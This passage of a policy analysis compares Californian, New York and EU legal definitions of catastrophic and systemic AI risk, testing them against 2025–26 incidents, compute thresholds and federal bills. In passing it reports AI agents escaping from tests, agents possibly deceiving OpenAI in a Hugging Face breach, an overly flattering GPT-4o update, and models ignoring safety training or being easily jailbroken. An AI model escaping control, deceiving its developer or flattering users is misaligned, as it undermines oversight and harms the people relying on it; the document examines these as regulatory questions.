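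The list of causes is a second barrier. California treats encouraging or assisting a suicide as a separate crime from murder, and SB 53 lists murder but not the other crime. A developer therefore has no duty under the act to assess the risk that its chatbot will worsen users' mental health, however many people use it.

A family might argue that the case fits the category of critical safety incident that covers a single death from loss of control. But "loss of control" more naturally describes a model that its developer or user can no longer direct or stop than a chatbot that ignores its safety training, serious as that failure is. OpenAI could retrain or withdraw GPT-4o at any time, and in April 2025 it withdrew one unusually flattering update within days.

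The old definition of critical harm did not require the harm to come from a single incident. New York's manslaughter law includes intentionally helping someone to commit suicide, so the model's conduct could have counted as a cause under that definition. The suits would probably still have fallen short, because those filed by the end of 2025 concerned far fewer than 100 deaths, and the state would have had to prove the model's role in each one. The developer could also have argued that a user who takes part in every exchange is intervening in the model's conduct.

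The EU's definition can cover harm that builds up over many conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported 800 million weekly users that month, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. At that scale, a small change in how a model responds could affect public health, though the estimate is not evidence that ChatGPT harmed any of these users.

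The result again depends on whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Character.AI could say that its models were less advanced than the leading ones, which suggests that the danger does not depend on frontier capabilities. OpenAI's critics could answer that people confide more in a model that remembers them and seems to understand them, and that both abilities improve as models advance. The code's specified risk of harmful manipulation fits poorly because it concerns deliberate influence. A signatory would have to consider the danger under public mental health in its open search, but could then decide that it was not systemic.

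A signatory that leaves the risk out may still have to report a death as a serious incident. The EU's duties would have come late for GPT-4o in any case, because the AI Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before August 2025.

### Results

In the table, "harm" means that the damage done meets the definition, and "risk" means that the developer has to assess the danger.

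| Event | Harm under the current state laws | Risk under the current state laws | Harm under New York's repealed definition | Risk under the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | No: known losses too small, and people made the main decisions | Yes: a similar attack could run unsupervised | No: same reasons | Yes: cyber offence |
| Binance theft, 2026 | Probably not: the thieves appear to have directed the tool | Yes, for theft by a model acting alone | Probably not: human intervention | Yes: cyber offence |
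| Agents that escaped from tests, 2026 | No: losses too small | Yes: cyberattack and loss of control | No: losses too small | Yes for models on the market; disputed for testing before release |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | No: cause not listed | No | No: too few deaths or serious injuries | Firm's judgment, depending on specificity |
| Deaths linked to chatbots | No: separate incidents, and cause not listed | No | Probably not: fewer than 100 deaths | Firm's judgment, depending on specificity |

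None of the five events, including a theft of $6.3 billion, clearly caused harm that meets the state definition. The definition works better as a guide to what developers must assess. It covers the dangers behind all three hacking cases, but gives developers no reason to examine the harms to people in the last two events. The EU code makes a similar distinction in practice, naming cyber offence and loss of control but leaving intimate images and mental health to each company's judgment. Enforcement could widen the difference in how these two groups of risks are treated. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT urged the Commission not to spend its resources only on cyber offence and loss of control, the subjects of its first inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

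## What the definitions leave out, and the arguments over widening them

The Grok images and the deaths linked to chatbots fall outside the state definition of catastrophic risk mainly because the harm did not come from any of the causes the definition lists. Other dangers fall outside it because the damage builds up over many incidents, or because the model took too little computation to train. The EU definition also has gaps, most of which result from its requirement that a risk be specific to the most capable models.

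### Harms that never count under the state laws

Some harms cannot be catastrophic under the state laws at any scale, because they involve no death, serious injury or loss of property:

- a hiring model that ranks millions of applicants lower because of their ethnic group
- personalised false messages that change the result of an election
- a model that works out the names and home addresses of 5 million people from their anonymous posts
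- the loss of 2 million jobs to automation, since future wages are not property in the ordinary sense
- a governing party that uses a model to monitor its opponents and block their careers

A harm can also be large enough but be excluded because its cause is not listed. This rules out medical errors, bombs made with conventional explosives and, on the likelier reading, cyberattacks that people direct. Theft by false pretense is listed, but 100,000 separate frauds would still be excluded because they are not a single incident.

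The definition covers automated AI research only indirectly. If a company's models design their own successors and staff approve the results without fully understanding them, but nobody is hurt and no model has evaded control, the research itself is not a catastrophic risk. The company would have to assess only whether the research could foreseeably lead to one of the listed incidents. Singer and colleagues, in their Carnegie Endowment report, list the full automation of AI research among the problems California still has to address.

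### Models below the computing threshold

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the same danger from a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count. The limit excludes more models than most people assumed when the act passed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less computation than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

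SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, but those Claude models still fall outside the definition. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish confirmed that the company's figure already includes this later training.

The counting rule matters more for models built on one another. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and uses 3 × 10^25 more to turn it into a product, for a total of 9 × 10^25. If the company then uses another 3 × 10^25 to improve that product, the new version reaches 1.2 × 10^26 and is a frontier model. If it instead uses the same amount to make a second product from the base model, each product totals 9 × 10^25 and neither is covered. The rule also does not clearly count the computation used to train a larger model whose output a developer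 uses as training data. New York's original act covered some models made this way, but the current one does not.

For models below the threshold, SB 53 does not require a large developer to apply its framework, summarise an assessment of catastrophic risk or report critical safety incidents. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving smaller models, according to AGORA's copy of the act. A company does not have to promise in its framework to cover all its models, but if it does, it would probably have to keep that promise.

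Anthropic remains subject to the act if it has trained at least one model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. A commenter on backslashN's post guessed that its biggest models, Mythos and Fable, exceed it, and Anthropic has published a framework for SB 53. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would not be a frontier developer. Soon after the act passed, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose latest models fell below the threshold even though US government tests had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

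Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its 10^26 threshold as a starting point. According to IT之家, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. IT之家 also reports that he said reliance on the threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, but it doesn't say how much computing power was used to train the OpenAI models involved. If those models were below 10^26, California's reporting duty did not apply to that breach, whether or not the agents deceived OpenAI.

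The EU's lower threshold closes much of this gap, because it would cover a Claude model trained with, for example, 5 × 10^25 operations.

### The broader definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk a second time, in the chapter that protects employees who report dangers. This definition has the same casualty and dollar thresholds, causes and exclusions, but refers to a "foundation model" instead of a frontier model. It therefore covers any of a frontier developer's broadly trained, general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation went into them.

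Suppose a safety researcher at such a company finds that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations gives expert-level help with nerve agents. The main chapter does not require the company to assess that danger. But if the researcher reasonably believes the model poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the company may not retaliate against the researcher for telling the attorney general.

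The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a sales engineer who noticed the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also does not cover staff at a company that has never trained or begun to train a frontier model.

The whistleblower chapter also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. The theft of a model's weights counts there if it leads to property damage, while the main chapter requires death or bodily injury.

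The two definitions show that lawmakers did not think smaller models were harmless. They accept in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed". A practical reason to treat the two chapters differently is that protecting whistleblowers requires little of a company unless an employee sees a danger, whereas a duty to assess every small model would require work each time. This reason is weaker for the Claude models, because Anthropic is a large company and some of those models were at the frontier.

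### What the EU definition leaves out

The EU definition can cover every harm in the list above, but only if the harm is specific to high-impact capabilities. This condition may exclude fake sexual images, much ordinary bias, and medical errors that older models make just as often, no matter how many people these harms affect.

The rules do not cover less capable models unless the Commission designates them. A provider of a small chatbot popular with teenagers, for example, has no duty under Article 55 to assess its effect on their mental health.

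The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion is wider than the one in the state laws, which covers only lawful activity of the US federal government. The exemption for research and testing before release is disputed.

Another gap affects what regulators learn after something goes wrong. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the reporting duty depends on one definition, that of a serious incident, whose scope is unclear. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident at RubyGems, a software package service, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this and recommends interpreting the duty according to its purpose.

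### Which other laws cover the omitted harms

Many of these harms are already illegal or can lead to compensation. But punishing someone after the harm does not fully replace a duty to look for the danger beforehand, and the laws that require an assessment often apply to the company using a model instead of the one that made it.

| Harm | Other laws that may apply | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in hiring | US anti-discrimination law; EU rules on high-risk systems from December 2027 | Duties fall mainly on employers and makers of recruitment software |
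| Suicide and self-harm linked to chatbots | Companion chatbot laws; consumer protection; product liability | Few duties to study effects on mental health across all users |
| Manipulation of elections | EU Digital Services Act (DSA); AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation | No general duty on model developers in the United States |
| Invasion of privacy | EU data protection law; California privacy law | Little in US law to stop a private user from identifying strangers |
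| Sexual images made without consent | State laws; federal Take It Down Act; EU ban added in 2026 | US laws mostly act after someone shares an image |
| Medical errors | Medical device rules; malpractice and product liability | General-purpose chatbots often fall outside device rules |
| Human-directed cyberattacks | Computer crime laws; EU code | US criminal law punishes the attackers but gives developers no duty to assess |
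| Concentration of power | Constitutional and competition law; the code's open search | No law clearly requires a developer to address it |

ZwillGen (2025), an American law firm, says that some state bills target frontier models while others target particular uses, such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is of the second kind. It requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and lets people injured by a violation sue. It addresses harms like the deaths described earlier, regardless of how many people are affected or how much computation the model used.

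Compensation law is also becoming more useful. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. From 9 December 2026, the EU's new rules on defective products expressly cover software, including AI, and allow compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. These laws give developers a financial reason to look for dangers, though a victim must still show that a defect caused the harm.

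The overlap is weakest for dangers with no obvious individual victim. A person rejected by a biased hiring tool can sue, but anyone would struggle to sue over a small group gaining too much power or AI research becoming too fast to supervise.

### The case for narrow definitions

Supporters of narrow laws argue that companies need to know what the law requires of them. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds that states should keep their definitions consistent until Congress acts. It warns that compliance would become much harder if five or ten more states wrote their own definitions. Its main example is New York's original act, but New York has since replaced that text with California's, so the two states' laws are now closer without federal action.

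Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin made a similar argument in July when they proposed the federal FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Franklin defending a "targeted approach" that covers only the few companies building the most advanced models. This is a good argument for exempting small companies but a weaker one for limiting the kinds of harm that a company with billions in revenue must examine.

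Difficulty of measurement is a reason to leave out vague harms such as damage to society, but not discrimination. Catastrophic risks are also supposed to be easier to measure than social harms, and some are, since a laboratory can test whether a model corrects errors in a chemical synthesis. But turning that result into a probability that 51 people will die requires guesses about terrorists, supplies and police work. A developer can measure bias in hiring more directly, by testing whether applicants' names affect their ranking.

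Freedom of speech is a more serious obstacle in the United States. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. The same year, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court upheld an order blocking a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content. A duty to publish an assessment of political manipulation by chatbots could fail for similar reasons, because a company would have to give opinions on contested political questions. A report on whether a model can help make nerve agents is much closer to an ordinary safety disclosure. This difference justifies caution about manipulation and disinformation, but it does not explain why the definitions leave out medical errors or hiring discrimination, which is unlawful conduct.

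Narrow definitions have also been easier to pass. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then signed SB 53 after lawmakers narrowed the causes of harm it covered, and two more states adopted the same definition within ten months. This political argument for narrow definitions has since weakened somewhat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes federal bills much tougher than those Congress was considering before the summer's AI incidents.

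Singer and colleagues defend the Californian approach on different grounds. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed, so SB 53 first makes companies produce evidence. This argument is persuasive for weapons and cyberattacks, but companies produce evidence only about the risks in the definition. After five years of SB 53, the state would know much more about biological weapons but nothing new about discrimination or mental health, so it would have little basis for deciding whether to add them.

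### The case for wider definitions

The main argument for a wider definition is that the omitted harms are more likely than the covered ones, and some have already happened. The EU negotiators and CDT made this argument when the code's drafters removed discrimination from the main list. Narrow laws direct a company's safety staff towards events that may never happen, while millions of people already use chatbots for medical questions and emotional support.

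A defender of narrow laws can reply that ordinary harms already have remedies. A patient can sue over a wrong dose, and a regulator can correct its rules after the first hundred cases, but nobody can undo a pandemic. This reply works best where a court can identify the victim and the cause. It also assumes that rules on how people use AI are less burdensome than rules on models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) disputes that assumption in a separate paper on frontier AI policy. Rules on uses can be as burdensome as rules on models, and often more so. If California relied on rules on uses to address discrimination, thousands of employers might each have to test for a fault that one developer could find and correct.

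Leaving out slow damage is harder to defend. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the paper on AI and platforms discussed earlier, distinguishes "decisive" disasters, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock brings them down. The single-incident rule excludes accumulative disasters almost by design. Lawmakers could reply that no single developer causes such a decline, so none could sensibly assess it. That is a fair objection to asking a company to predict the fall of a democracy, but it does not apply to 100,000 frauds committed with one company's model, which the developer can count.

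Firms also have a reason to read a definition narrowly, since each risk they accept as covered brings testing costs and possible penalties. LawAI's account of unreported incidents points to this problem, as does Karathanasis's worry that companies will call a risk serious but not systemic. However, widening a definition does not necessarily help. The EU definition is far wider than California's, and its breadth allows a signatory to conclude that discrimination is not systemic. A short list of named risks leaves less room for such a reading than a general phrase.

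A coalition of advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, set out a different priority in a letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026) in September. They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and require independent evaluations, and treated child safety rules for chatbots as an important but separate measure. This priority partly reflects a judgment about what the law should require companies to do. Adding discrimination to SB 53 would require a company to describe its approach to discrimination and follow it, but the approach could still be weak.

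The easiest omissions to correct are harms that meet the state thresholds but have causes the definitions do not list. The usual reasons for a narrow definition do not explain excluding a model whose dosing errors could kill 80 patients in one night, or whose code could help a gang shut down a city's hospitals. These harms can be counted, raise no special question of free speech and are as grave as the harms on the list. A legislature could add fatal malfunctions and expert-level help with cyberattacks while keeping the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Discrimination and manipulation would need a different measure of size, and probably a separate law.

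### How each definition can change

The annual review by California's Department of Technology does not cover the term "catastrophic risk", and only the legislature can act on the department's recommendations. But the definition of catastrophic risk uses the term "frontier model", so lawmakers would change its scope if they redefined that term. Lowering the frontier model threshold to 10^25 operations would bring many more models within the definition of catastrophic risk, even if its wording on harm stayed the same.

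The department must consider several conflicting criteria. Companies should be able to tell before training whether the act will apply, and outsiders should be able to check. A computing threshold meets the first criterion but not the second, since most laboratories keep their figures secret. McCandlish says that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train Claude. A threshold based on test results would track danger more closely, but a company cannot know those results before it trains the model. Reason Foundation describes a Michigan bill that uses spending instead, covering developers that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

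The department must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as that fits the act's purposes. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of compliance with the state's rule.

The agencies in New York and Illinois can recommend amendments in their annual reports, which begin in 2028 and 2029. New York's office can also write rules, which could clarify terms like "meaningful human oversight" but could not add a new kind of harm to the statute. Any of the three legislatures can amend its definition sooner, but a change in one state would end the uniformity that supporters of narrow laws value.

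In the EU, the rules that decide which models are covered are again easier to change than the definition of systemic risk. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold and the criteria for designating models through a delegated act, a legal measure that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. It can revise its guidelines on its own, and the code is due for review by mid-2027. Changing the definition, which is in Article 3(65), would require the Parliament and the Council to pass an amendment.

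There is evidence for both raising and lowering the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. That is far more than the rules were designed to cover, since they were meant for a handful of companies, and it favours a higher threshold. Anthropic's disclosure favours a lower one, because developers can now build leading models with less computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using computation only to identify models that deserve a closer look, and combining it with other measures. The EU's power to designate models follows this approach more closely than the state laws do.

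### Definitions in the federal proposals of 2026

Congress could change the American definitions faster than any state review could, by adopting its own or by overriding the state laws. The first important proposal of 2026 was a draft that Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override state laws for three years, and that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The draft became the FRONTIER Act in July. In their summary, the sponsors called for national standards on "catastrophic risk", the term the states use, along with independent audits and incident reporting.

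In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill's definition uses California's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

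This list is shorter than California's. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting autonomously. The nerve agent that injured 60 people in the earlier example would not count. The risk must also be "imminent", which is hard to apply to AI models. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a developer could argue that the risk was not imminent until somebody tried to make one.

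The draft covers more models than SB 53 because it sets the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected that the threshold would eventually include most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The definition in Anthropic's draft determines when the government may block a model, whereas California's determines what a company must assess and disclose. Blocking a model is a serious power, so a stricter test is easier to justify. But independent evaluators would have to report a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours only if it was "imminent" and of a listed kind, so the narrow wording would also limit what the government learned.

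Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the department would have to persuade a court, which would consider the harm that blocking the model might do to its developer, its users and the public. The draft would also override the three state laws and give the department no power to set or update standards, so widening the definition later would need another act of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

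By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals before it: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

| Proposal | Who tests models | How the government could stop a model | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft (October) | Independent evaluators that certify themselves | Court order, for an imminent risk of a listed kind | Overrides the state frontier laws |
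| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, without binding safety standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Power to block models it finds unacceptably dangerous | Leaves stronger laws in place |

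The SAFE AI Act would go furthest beyond the state definitions. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let a federal body limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development. These powers would address automated AI research directly, before it led to a weapon or a model escaping control. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That rule describes events like the attack on Hugging Face, which was far too small to count as catastrophic under California's law.

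Even so, the bill's sponsors present it mainly as a response to physical and security threats. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs says public safety, critical infrastructure and national security are at risk, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors' statements do not mention discrimination, privacy or election interference.

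Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and could then reconsider how much harm counts and from what causes.
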